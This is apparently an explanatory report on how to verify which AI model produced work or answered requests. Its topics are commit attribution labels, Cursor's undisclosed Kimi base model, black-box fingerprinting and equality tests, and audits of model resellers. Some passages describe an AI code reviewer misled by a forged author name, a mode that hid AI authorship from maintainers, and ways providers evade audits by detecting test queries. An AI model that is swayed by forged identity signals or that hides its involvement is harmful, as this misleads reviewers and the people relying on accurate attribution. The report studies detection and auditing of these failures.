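accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast
```

Anysphere makes Cursor. "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and "0317" is probably a date. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL".

The identifier is also a declaration, and somebody at Cursor could have typed anything there. It was still better evidence than the announcement, because it was used to direct requests to the right model and Cursor had no obvious reason to put a competitor's name in it unless the name was accurate. But outsiders could read it only briefly. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and VentureBeat reports that Cursor quickly blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

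The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports instead that Moonshot's own employees examined the model and found the connection. VentureBeat's account is better documented because it gives the method and the identifier, but both could be true.

Cursor confirmed the finding within hours. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity. Either way, the figure comes from Cursor, and nobody could check it from network traffic. Co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model.

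In a statement on 20 March, reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot benefits from being known as the source of a popular product, but its statement matches Cursor's admission, which was against Cursor's interest.

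Cursor then named the base model in its own documents. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on mostly code to prepare it for reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Rush names the base model in the first paragraph of *A technical report on Composer 2*. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it disclosed, as Sanger had promised, that the model was built on the same Kimi checkpoint.

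Cursor served the model it named, so this was not model substitution, and a commit that credited "Composer 2" would have been accurate throughout. The announcement left out which model Composer 2 was built on, and the Patchwright record has no field for this either. The extra training also changed the model's behaviour. The Decoder notes that Composer 2's benchmark results differ from Kimi K2.5's, so a test that compared the two models' answers might have correctly found them to be different models.

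Asking Composer 2 for its name would have been a poor way to find the base, since Kimi K2.5 itself often answers "Claude".

Whether the omission matters depends on what the customer wants to know. A company worried about where its source code is sent needs to know who hosts the model, and Moonshot named Fireworks as the host in its statement. The base model matters if the company is worried about flaws or biases from the original training, whoever hosts it. Using a particular base can also carry legal duties. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not at first have met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence. Moonshot said the partnership was authorised, which shows that Cursor had permission to use the model, but it didn't directly address whether Cursor had given the required credit.

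Two US House committees published a report in November 2026 on the spread of Chinese models through American companies, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Anysphere had told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out such models because of "geopolitical risk". Investigators could not have told from the name "Composer 2" alone whether the product depended on a Chinese model.

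### Labels that people remove

Some labels are missing because somebody chose to omit them. In the discussion that adithyassekhar started, one developer who felt "exposed" by the labels described giving Claude a standing rule not to label commits, then rewriting the whole history of the commits Claude had helped with. Someone replied, defending the labels as a way to recognise projects written mostly by AI.

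Claude Code source code that leaked in March 2026 included a mode for Anthropic's own staff that removed AI attribution from their contributions to public projects. On one reading, the mode protected internal names, because the attribution line Claude Code normally adds to a commit names the model, and an employee testing an unreleased model could reveal its name in a public commit. On the other reading, the mode hid from outside maintainers that an AI had written the code they were reviewing.

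The two readings are compatible, because removing the trailer both protects unreleased model names and hides the AI's involvement from maintainers. Protecting the names didn't strictly require removing it, since a trailer that credited only "Claude" would have hidden an unreleased model's name and still shown maintainers that an AI was involved. A generic trailer wouldn't protect internal names elsewhere in the message, but Anthropic would have needed a filter for those in any case. The missing trailer is also weaker evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead maintainers than it might seem, since any Claude Code user can turn the trailer off with one setting.

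The leaked code is good evidence that the mode existed. It doesn't show how often employees used it, or whether they disclosed the AI's role elsewhere, such as in a pull request discussion. A maintainer who received such a contribution would have seen an ordinary commit under a person's name.

### A code reviewer that trusted an author name

A false label can also mislead another AI system. In one security demonstration, an AI code reviewer gave weight to the forged author name on a change. Git lets a stranger commit under a respected maintainer's name, just as it lets an operator credit "Codex".

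Human reviewers make this mistake too, but an automated reviewer may repeat it on every change it receives, and an attacker can keep trying until a change gets through. This reviewer had only a name to go on, while Louck and colleagues' coding agent had a valid signature but inferred too much from it.

A safer reviewer would ignore the author field when judging code. If a project wants to treat known contributors differently, the software around the reviewer can check the account that opened the pull request or the commit's digital signature and apply the rule itself, so the model never has to decide whether a name is genuine.

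### When the named model is withdrawn

A correct label can become false without anyone editing it if the model it names is withdrawn. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month earlier. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on 12 June and that the models returned on 1 July.

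An agent that relied on one of these models had to stop or switch to another. If it switched, any model name its operator had typed by hand went out of date. The profile of an agent called ColonistOne has a hand-typed model field, so readers can't tell from it which model ran before or after the order. In a post, the agent proposes using a signed receipt for each run instead.

Outsiders can also use the withdrawal to check old records. If a commit dated 20 June credits one of the two models, then either the label or the date is wrong, or the author still had access that most customers had lost. The check catches only careless mistakes, because a forger can change both the model name and the date.

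### The kernel's shorter label

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have considered asking for less detail in their "Assisted-by" tag. The tag originally had to include the agent's name and the model's version, and Corbet's July 2026 patch would replace both with "LLM".

Dropping the version makes it harder to find patches from a faulty model. If developers later discovered that one model tended to introduce a particular kind of memory error, they would have to recheck every AI-assisted patch, because the label "LLM" wouldn't let them search for that model by name.

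But the list would be only as accurate as the labels. Models get their version wrong more often than any other detail about themselves, and a contributor who uses an editor's automatic model selection may not know it either. Maintainers receive patches as text, with no session logs to check the labels against. Contributors can remember whether they used an LLM far more reliably than which version answered each request.

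Ryabitsev suggests that contributors list what they used the LLM for, which is information reviewers need. If an LLM wrote a patch's tests, reviewers need to look closely at what those tests check, whichever model wrote them. The submitter remains responsible for the patch, and reviewers can ask them about it.

### How common such failures are

We can't tell from these incidents how often labels are wrong, because each came to light for a reason that has little to do with how common such errors are. Fynn could read Cursor's identifier because the company had not blocked a kind of interception that it normally blocked. The staff mode in Claude Code became public through a leak. If neither had happened, both labels would have looked the same.

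VS Code falsely credited an AI with the work of people who knew what they had written and had reason to object. Almost nobody is annoyed when an AI's credit is missing, so public complaints will overrepresent errors that credit an AI with human work relative to those that leave an AI out.

Even for VS Code, the reports give no count of the false trailers. A search could find every commit that credited Copilot between the two releases, but it couldn't distinguish commits written by an agent from those where the developer accepted a single comma or used no AI. Fynn's post had 2.6 million views, which measures interest in Cursor, not the number of products with an undisclosed base model.

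Estimating how often labels are wrong or missing would require a sample of work chosen before anyone knew which labels were wrong, and session or provider logs to check the work against. The sample would have to include unlabelled work, because a large share of agent commits can lack labels, as the Lean project found. Companies that run coding agents hold many of these logs, but outsiders generally don't.

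## Black-box tests of which model is answering

A client who doubts that a service is running larch-4.1 can compare the service's answers with answers from the real larch-4.1. Researchers call this black-box testing, because the tester sees only the questions and answers. It works because each model's answers follow fairly stable patterns, or a behavioural fingerprint, even on questions with no right answer.

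### Forty one-word questions

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models with requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same few answers, such as "lavender". But a model that answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, tends to repeat it, and such unusual answers help tell models apart.

Parikh put 96 of these questions to 94 models, eight times each. Six rounds of answers made up each model's profile, and the other two served as test answers. For a set of answers from an unknown service, the method computes a score for every candidate model:

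```
score = sum over answers of log( (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V) )
```

Here n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer in its profile, and N is the number of answers to that question in the profile. V is the number of different answers to the question across all the models, plus one. The fraction estimates how likely the candidate is to give the answer, and the candidate with the highest total is the best match. Without the added 0.1, a single answer missing from a candidate's profile would rule that candidate out.

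Suppose the service answers "petrichor", which model A gave six times out of six and model B never gave. The denominator is the same for both models, so this answer favours A by (6 + 0.1) / (0 + 0.1), or 61 to 1. The service then names "blue" as a colour, which A gave three times out of six and B five times. That favours B by 5.1 / 3.1, or about 1.6 to 1. Together, the two answers favour A by about 37 to 1.

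These ratios are not reliable betting odds. If B answers "petrichor" 5% of the time, it has a 74% chance of never doing so in six tries, and the true ratio can't be more than 20 to 1. The ratio also depends on the added constant. It would be 601 to 1 with a constant of 0.01 and 7 to 1 with a constant of 1. Yet Parikh found the same accuracy with 0.01 as with 0.1, and only about five points less with 1. The method is therefore better for ranking candidates than for measuring how certain the result is.

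The table shows how often it chose the exact model. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Questions | One answer each | Two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

A simpler method, which counts how often the answers match each model's most common answer, reached only 76% with 40 answers. It ignores less common answers, which help considerably to distinguish models that share their most common ones.

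A system prompt lowers accuracy. When Parikh retested 14 models with 20 questions, each asked twice, accuracy was 90% without a system prompt, 82% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 74% with "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." The loss was 6 to 16 percentage points across every number of questions Parikh tried. Asking more questions makes up for much of it. With 31 questions, each asked four times, accuracy was 94% with the first prompt and 91% with the second.

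The method always chooses one of its 94 models, so it would match a model outside the list to the closest profile. It can also identify a compressed or modified copy as the claimed model, because the copy may still be closer to the original than to any other model on the list.

### Testing for an exact match

An equality test is stricter because it checks whether two sets of answers come from the same model in the same configuration. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect completions of the same prompts from a service and from a trusted copy of the model. They then count the positions where two completions have the same token.

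Suppose two completions from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service agree at 14, and one from each agree at 9. The test statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. To see how large a value chance can produce, the tester pools the completions, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of 8 or more, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

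With about ten completions for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed and watermarked versions of a model. It detected every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where it missed about a quarter of the swaps between some pairs.

Small changes are much harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the same test caught fewer than 20% of swaps to an 8-bit version of a small model. When a service used the 8-bit version of a larger model for only a fifth of its answers, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest service. Classifiers trained to recognise the text of 8-bit versions were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

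*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates many answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, then scores these and the service's answer by how highly the local model ranks their tokens. If the service runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores. Scores that cluster at one end over many prompts suggest a different model. The test requires a copy of the weights, so it can't check closed models such as Claude. The paper also doesn't try the test against a provider that fully understands the method.

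Short answers make equality tests cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service five questions, 50 times each. Each question asks the model to pick from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. They then compare how often it picks each option with the frequencies in 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct, and each audit cost less than five US cents. These results are for complete substitution with known settings, the easiest conditions for such a test.

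### Tool choices and reasoning summaries

Some fingerprinting methods use a trained classifier instead of counting answers. The best known, LLMmap, identifies 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight specially written questions, according to Parikh. Identifying a new model requires new reference answers, and a provider's hidden prompt can change the wording that the classifier relies on.

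AgentProv, the test by Wang and colleagues, examines a model's choice of tools rather than its text. The tester gives the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several calendar tools that would do the job equally well. The tools appear in random order with descriptions of similar length, so the choice depends mostly on the model's preferences. The full test repeats each of 20 such tasks 50 times.

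If the trusted model chooses one calendar tool 70% of the time and a second 20%, while the service chooses them 40% and 50% of the time, both differences are 0.3. The test squares and adds them, which gives 0.18 for this task before scaling, then adds the results for all 20 tasks. Random reshuffling shows how large a total would arise by chance, as in Gao and colleagues' test.

AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of different models that Wang and colleagues tried and flagged none of 36 models compared with themselves. They then left five models unchanged and added three system prompts to each: a single space, a short generic sentence and a longer customer-service prompt. Any flag in these 15 trials was a false accusation:

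| Test | False accusations out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 10 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 8 |
| Adapted LLMmap | 3 |
| AgentProv | 1 |

A single space made Model Equality Testing flag three of the five models. The difference between the tests is large, but 15 trials are too few to measure AgentProv's rate precisely. The true rate could be close to zero or around 30%.

In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) check the short reasoning summaries that some services show with an answer. Before the service launches, an auditor secretly selects about 30% of the vocabulary for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words more often. The auditor can later count those words in a summary to see whether it matches the claimed model.

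With the false accusation rate set at 1%, the method caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. When the researchers rewrote the summaries through another language, detection fell to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. The provider also has to install the add-on, so a client can't use the method alone. A matching summary doesn't prove that the same model wrote the answer, because a provider can produce the two separately.

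### Why honest providers fail

The equality tests above compare a service with the claimed model in one reference configuration, but honest providers often use a different one. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for coding agents, whose providers may add a system prompt or project notes, switch reasoning on or off, change how randomly the model picks words, or run official 8-bit weights.

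Lu and colleagues audited honest services that ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations. They wrongly flagged 68.6% of the audits when they compared the services only with the default configuration, and 1.4% when they compared the same evidence with all nine. For the seven other models in the study, the rates ranged from 5.6% to 86.8% with one configuration and from 0% to 7.1% with all the permitted ones.

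Collecting more evidence makes false accusations more common. In the tests on open-weight models, the average rate based on the agents' behaviour rose from 23.7% to 37.0% with four batches of tasks instead of one. A model behaves differently with reasoning switched off than with it on. A larger test is more likely to detect that difference, and a tester who assumes a single configuration will mistake it for a change of model.

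Tolerating small differences doesn't work either. On the researchers' scale, honest services using three of the permitted configurations were typically 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default. Three altered versions of the same model, including a 4-bit one, were only 1.7 to 3.1 units away. A test with a tolerance wide enough to accept every honest service also accepted all three altered versions, and caught only 26.3% of substitutes overall.

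### How CertClaim handles several configurations

CertClaim changes the claim that the auditor tests from "this service behaves like larch-4.1 in its default configuration" to "this service behaves like larch-4.1 in at least one permitted configuration". Statisticians call the second claim a composite hypothesis. To reject it, the auditor has to rule out every permitted configuration.

The auditor first lists the permitted configurations, using public sources such as the developer's recommended settings. Lu and colleagues listed six to nine per model. The auditor then runs coding tasks on a trusted copy in each configuration to learn how an honest service would behave. For a closed model, the auditor uses the developer's own service instead of a trusted copy.

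Next, the auditor gives the suspect service similar tasks through the auditor's own harness. Each batch has three tasks, and the service does each one twice, with one detail changed between runs, such as whether a temporary error occurs. The evidence includes the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests files, and the number and length of its calls. The auditor also asks separate questions from earlier tests, because these can reveal changes in the weights that hardly affect the agent's work.

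For each configuration, every kind of evidence gives a p-value, the chance that an honest service in that configuration would produce evidence at least this unusual. CertClaim multiplies the smallest p-value for each configuration by the number of kinds of evidence, to correct for picking the smallest. It rejects the claimed model only if the result is 0.05 or less for every configuration.

An invented example with two configurations shows why the order of these steps matters:

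| Configuration | p-value from agent's work | p-value from separate questions | Smaller value × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Reasoning off | 0.004 | 0.45 | 0.008 |

The agent's work looks normal for a model with reasoning on, and the answers to the separate questions look normal for one with reasoning off. Neither configuration explains both kinds of evidence, so CertClaim rejects the claim. The service would pass if the auditor matched each kind of evidence to its own best configuration. In one test, a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B ran in a permitted configuration. Combining the evidence within each configuration caught it every time, while matching each kind separately caught it 66.7% of the time.

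This procedure also limits the chance of falsely accusing an honest service to 5%, however many configurations are on the list. An honest service is running one of the listed configurations, and CertClaim can reject the claim only if it rules out all of them, including the one in use. The chance of wrongly ruling out that one is at most 5%.

### Results for eight claimed models

Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim in 18 combinations of claimed model, harness and task set. The table shows results for the eight claimed models with one harness and one task set. The measure is again AUC, which here is the chance that a substitute looks more suspicious than an honest service.

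| Claimed model | Model Equality Testing | LLMmap | AgentProv | CertClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.591 | 0.390 | 0.803 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.655 | 0.873 | 0.777 | 1.000 |
| Devstral | 0.647 | 0.712 | 0.578 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.764 | 0.863 | 0.653 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.877 | 0.903 | 1.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.708 | 1.000 |
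| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.812 | 0.992 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

LLMmap's score of 0.390 for Qwen3.5-27B means that it tended to rate honest services as more suspicious than substitutes. CertClaim detected an average of 97.0% of substitutes across all 18 combinations, with the false accusation rate set at 1%.

Most of CertClaim's misses were blends of Devstral with an older Devstral version. When the older version made up a quarter of the blend or less, the blend behaved more like the default Devstral than some honest configurations did. No test in the study reliably detected these blends. They may matter little to a client who cares only about the quality of the work, but one who needs exactly the model in the contract can't rely on the test to rule them out.

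The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older tests. Lu and colleagues rebuilt AgentProv from its description, and their version flagged 20% of honest services even in the default configuration, whereas Wang and colleagues had found no false accusations among their 36 unchanged models. Lu and colleagues also counted a test as valid if its measured false accusation rate was statistically compatible with 5%, so CertClaim passed with a rate of 7.1% for Qwen3-Coder.

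The 5% limit also depends on a complete list. An honest provider with an unusual system prompt may fail the audit if that prompt isn't on the list. The limit also assumes that the service keeps one configuration throughout the audit, but a provider may adjust its settings under heavy load. A contract between client and provider could help by stating which configurations are allowed.

### Replacing only some of the answers

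A reseller can save money by sending only part of its traffic to a cheaper model. With one batch of tasks, CertClaim detected between 70.8% and 100% of the services that sent about a quarter of their traffic to a substitute, depending on the claimed model. When GPT-4o-mini was used in place of GPT-4o, AgentProv detected it at 60% of the requests, but not at half.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for lower rates of substitution. The test uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. A provider's settings tend to make all the answers a little more or less surprising, while a substitute adds a few answers that stand out. The test first estimates the sampling temperature (how randomly the service picks words) that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than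 three standard deviations above what is expected. The limit for this count comes from 16 to 19 permitted configurations, so this is also a test of a composite hypothesis.

On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the highest false accusation rate was 6.9%. In 13 of 16 experiments, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a service that replaced 10% of its answers, using 200 requests. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced 10% of the short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the detection rate was 33% or 42%, depending on who hosted the older model. With long answers from the older model's own developer, the rate was zero.

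Mei and colleagues classified services as honest based mainly on the services' own statements and a short test of their settings. If a service used a substitute that the test missed, they would have counted this as a correct pass. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of the audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the permitted list included a generic system prompt.

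### Long conversations

Most of these tests start a new conversation for each question, but agents work in long sessions. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) examined a reseller that uses the claimed model for the first four turns of a conversation and a cheaper one for the next four. The switch saves 52% to 61% of the cost, because the client's software resends the whole conversation at every turn and the later turns therefore use most of the tokens.

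After a switch, the cheaper model tends to imitate the style of the earlier answers. A classifier recognised DeepSeek as a substitute for Claude Sonnet 97% of the time in DeepSeek's own conversations, but 72% after a switch. For the smaller Claude Haiku, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

A long conversation also changes the genuine model's answers. When Tian compared answers from late in a conversation with answers from new ones, a test that asked for random numbers wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet in 28% of sessions and Google's Gemma 27B in all of them. Gemma usually chose 3 as its random digit in new conversations but 7 in long ones. Model Equality Testing flagged each of the nine genuine models in at least 55% of trials.

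Tian's LINEUP sends the same conversation to the claimed model's official service several times, then ranks the suspect answer among the official ones by how typical it is of the claimed model. With four official answers, an honest service's answer will come last by chance one time in five, so a single turn is weak evidence. An honest service would come last four turns in a row only once in 625 times. In tests on two closed models, LINEUP had a false accusation rate of 5.6% and caught 81% of substitutions after four turns. The 16 official answers needed for four turns cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. The official model must use the same sampling and reasoning settings as the suspect service, and a client may not know those settings.

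### What a pass or a failure can establish

These tests need a trusted reference for how the claimed model behaves. For an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can produce one by running the model, but for a closed model the only reference is usually the developer's own service. The tests can then check a reseller but not the developer. If Anthropic replaced a model on its own servers without changing the name, the new model's answers would become the reference. A tester who had saved earlier answers could detect a change, but couldn't tell whether the model or its settings had changed.

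Miao and colleagues stress that their test checks a model's behaviour, not its weights, and Wang and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't prove substitution or misconduct. A hidden prompt, a search tool or a change in reasoning mode can also make a test fail. A client should ask the provider which settings it used before accusing it. An unusually high token count on the bill can be a sign of added text, such as a hidden prompt, but a different model can also count tokens differently.

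A provider can also easily recognise many tests and relay them to the genuine model. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of test questions of several common kinds while flagging only 1% of ordinary requests. Lu and colleagues simulated a provider that sent half of one set of CertClaim's separate questions to the genuine Qwen3.5-27B and used altered versions of the model for everything else. Detection of the two versions closest to the genuine model fell from 100% to 15% for one and 10% for the other.

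Realistic tasks are harder to recognise as audits. After seeing ten leaked audits, a classifier could identify at least 99.6% of CertClaim's artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of audits that used real problems from public software projects. LINEUP goes further by testing turns from ordinary conversations. Neither method helps if the provider knows which accounts belong to auditors and sends all their requests to the genuine model. Auditors can reduce this risk by using ordinary customer accounts.

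A pass also covers only the period of the test, since a provider can change models the next day. Regular testing shortens the gaps between tests but creates more chances for a false accusation. If a client tests an honest provider every week with a 5% false accusation rate, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 93%. Lowering the weekly rate to 0.1% reduces this to about 5%, but the test then needs more questions or misses more substitutes.

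The client could instead repeat any failed test with new questions before accusing the provider. If the errors are random and independent, an honest provider will fail both tests only once in 400 times. But a provider that uses a system prompt missing from the permitted list may fail every time, because that error isn't random.

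## Audits of services that sell access to named models

Researchers have run such tests on services that anyone can pay to use. In one audit, 4% of the services failed, and in another, 46% did. Both audits defined failure the same way, so the gap probably comes mostly from which sellers they tested. Other audits used broader definitions, which can raise the failure rate.

### Unofficial resellers

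OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access to their models in some countries, including China, so resellers sell it there. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", their term for services that resell access through their own accounts, get around the developers' regional limits and don't document where they send customers' requests.

To find unofficial resellers, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. The code for 92 of these papers called a language model service, and 21 of the 92 used an unofficial reseller. The researchers searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses, found more projects and resellers, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 resellers in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and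 four have since closed.

From September to December 2025, Zhang and colleagues audited three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models, which gives 24 endpoints. The researchers used LLMmap to find which of 60 known models each endpoint's answers most resembled:

| Model sold | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
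| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as sold |
| GPT-5-mini | as sold, but distant | as sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | as sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | as sold, but distant | as sold | as sold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as sold, but distant | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

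Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Another three (12.5%) matched the right one, but their answers were unusually far from the official service's. In a controlled trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of checks where the model was correctly labeled, so chance can't explain 11 failures.

Only four of the 11 matched another company's model. The other seven matched another model from the same developer, and some of these would make little sense as fraud. Reseller A's GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o, which is larger and costs more to run. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat were the same model with reasoning switched on and off, so those two failures may come from that setting.

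The GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, probably weren't serving it, though the match makes them look like the worst cases. GLM-4-9B was the closest match among the 60 candidates, but not a very close one. These endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a mathematics competition where GPT-5 solves most of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of them when the researchers tested it.

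Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model ran but doesn't prove it. They use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint sold under one name matches another model, but add that this doesn't show what the operator intended. A reseller may not know that the model was switched. Reseller E, for example, buys from more than 54 suppliers, any of which could have made the switch.

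An endpoint can pass an identity check and still give much worse answers than the official service. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed, but they averaged only about 37% on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, compared with 83.82% for the official service. On a legal test they trailed by 40 to 43 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning disabled or reduced to save money. But the three MedQA scores were within a point of each other, which would be odd if each reseller had cut costs in its own way. A shared supplier could explain the similarity, as could a limit on answer length that the resellers' software applied to the researchers' requests.

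Zhang and colleagues describe three pricing patterns. Reseller A charged the official price for a model sold as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B. Reseller H charged 9% more than OpenAI for a model sold as GPT-4o-mini that matched Qwen2.5-7B. Reseller A also charged about seven times Google's price for a model sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers describe the last pattern as selling a cheaper model at a premium, but in their price list Google charges more for 2.5 Flash than for 2.0 Flash, so the reseller wouldn't have saved anything by switching models.

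### Gateways and relays

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which offer several companies' models through one account. They asked each model 55 questions, five times each, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer came from the model named. The table compares the official services with the best and worst gateway for each model:

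| Model | Official service | Best gateway | Worst gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 95% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 97% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 96% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 97% | 58% |

The classifier looks at features such as answer length and the number of reasoning steps, so a gateway that ran the real GPT-5 with less reasoning might also score badly. The 13% therefore doesn't mean that another model wrote the other 87% of the answers. Lin and colleagues say only that the gateways "may" have sent requests to other models.

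A gateway's score for one model does not reliably predict its scores for other models. One gateway scored 35% for GPT-5 and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another scored 94% for GPT-5 and 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 resellers, also called relays, that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. It used questions that the official models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often miss, and flagged a relay if its accuracy on at least one model differed significantly from the official service's. It flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence that cheap relays are worse. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but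 their 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

The flagged relays differed widely in how far their accuracy was from the official service's. One relay answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly. Another was flagged for a gap of less than six points.

Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven gained or lost a flag. One relay's Astra matched the official service in the first round but was 25 points behind in the second, while another's recovered from a 24-point deficit. The relays may have changed models or settings between rounds. The researchers didn't retest the official service against itself in the same way, so they don't know how often a flag changes when the model and settings stay the same.

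The test doesn't rule out substitution at the relays it didn't flag, either. In a simulation where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna replaced Astra for a quarter of the answers, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

### The OpenRouter audit

Unlike the unofficial resellers, OpenRouter names the companies that answer its customers' requests and lets the customer choose one. On 2 October 2026, Parikh put the 96 one-word questions to 96 endpoints there, which between them sold 13 open-weight models. The whole audit cost $7.20. For 92 of the endpoints, the closest of the 94 candidate models was the one on the label. These are the other four:

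| Model sold | Closest match | Rank of the model sold among 94 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | Gemma 4 under the wrong name |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Right model, reasoning off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

Parikh investigated these services partly through their bills. Providers charge by the token and report how many each request contained. The same message can have a different token count on Llama than on Gemma, and a hidden prompt adds the same number of tokens to every message.

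Parikh sent three short messages to the supposed Llama 4 Maverick:

| Message | Endpoint under test | Gemma 4 elsewhere | Llama 4 Maverick elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for today's date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Asks for any earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Asks for its name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

Two of the endpoint's three replies to the last question also gave its name as Gemma 4, from Google DeepMind. Replies from two other providers' Maverick endpoints gave Llama and Meta every time. So the model had identified itself correctly despite the seller's wrong label. Because models so often get their names wrong, its statement alone would have been much weaker evidence, but the answers to the one-word questions and the token counts both supported it.

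Customers who left the choice of provider to OpenRouter could easily have reached this endpoint. On the day of the audit, four of ten such requests for Maverick returned this endpoint's token counts. Parikh told the provider on 14 October. It replied that it was serving Meta's official release, and didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint. The evidence doesn't show whether someone at the provider chose Gemma deliberately or loaded the wrong file.

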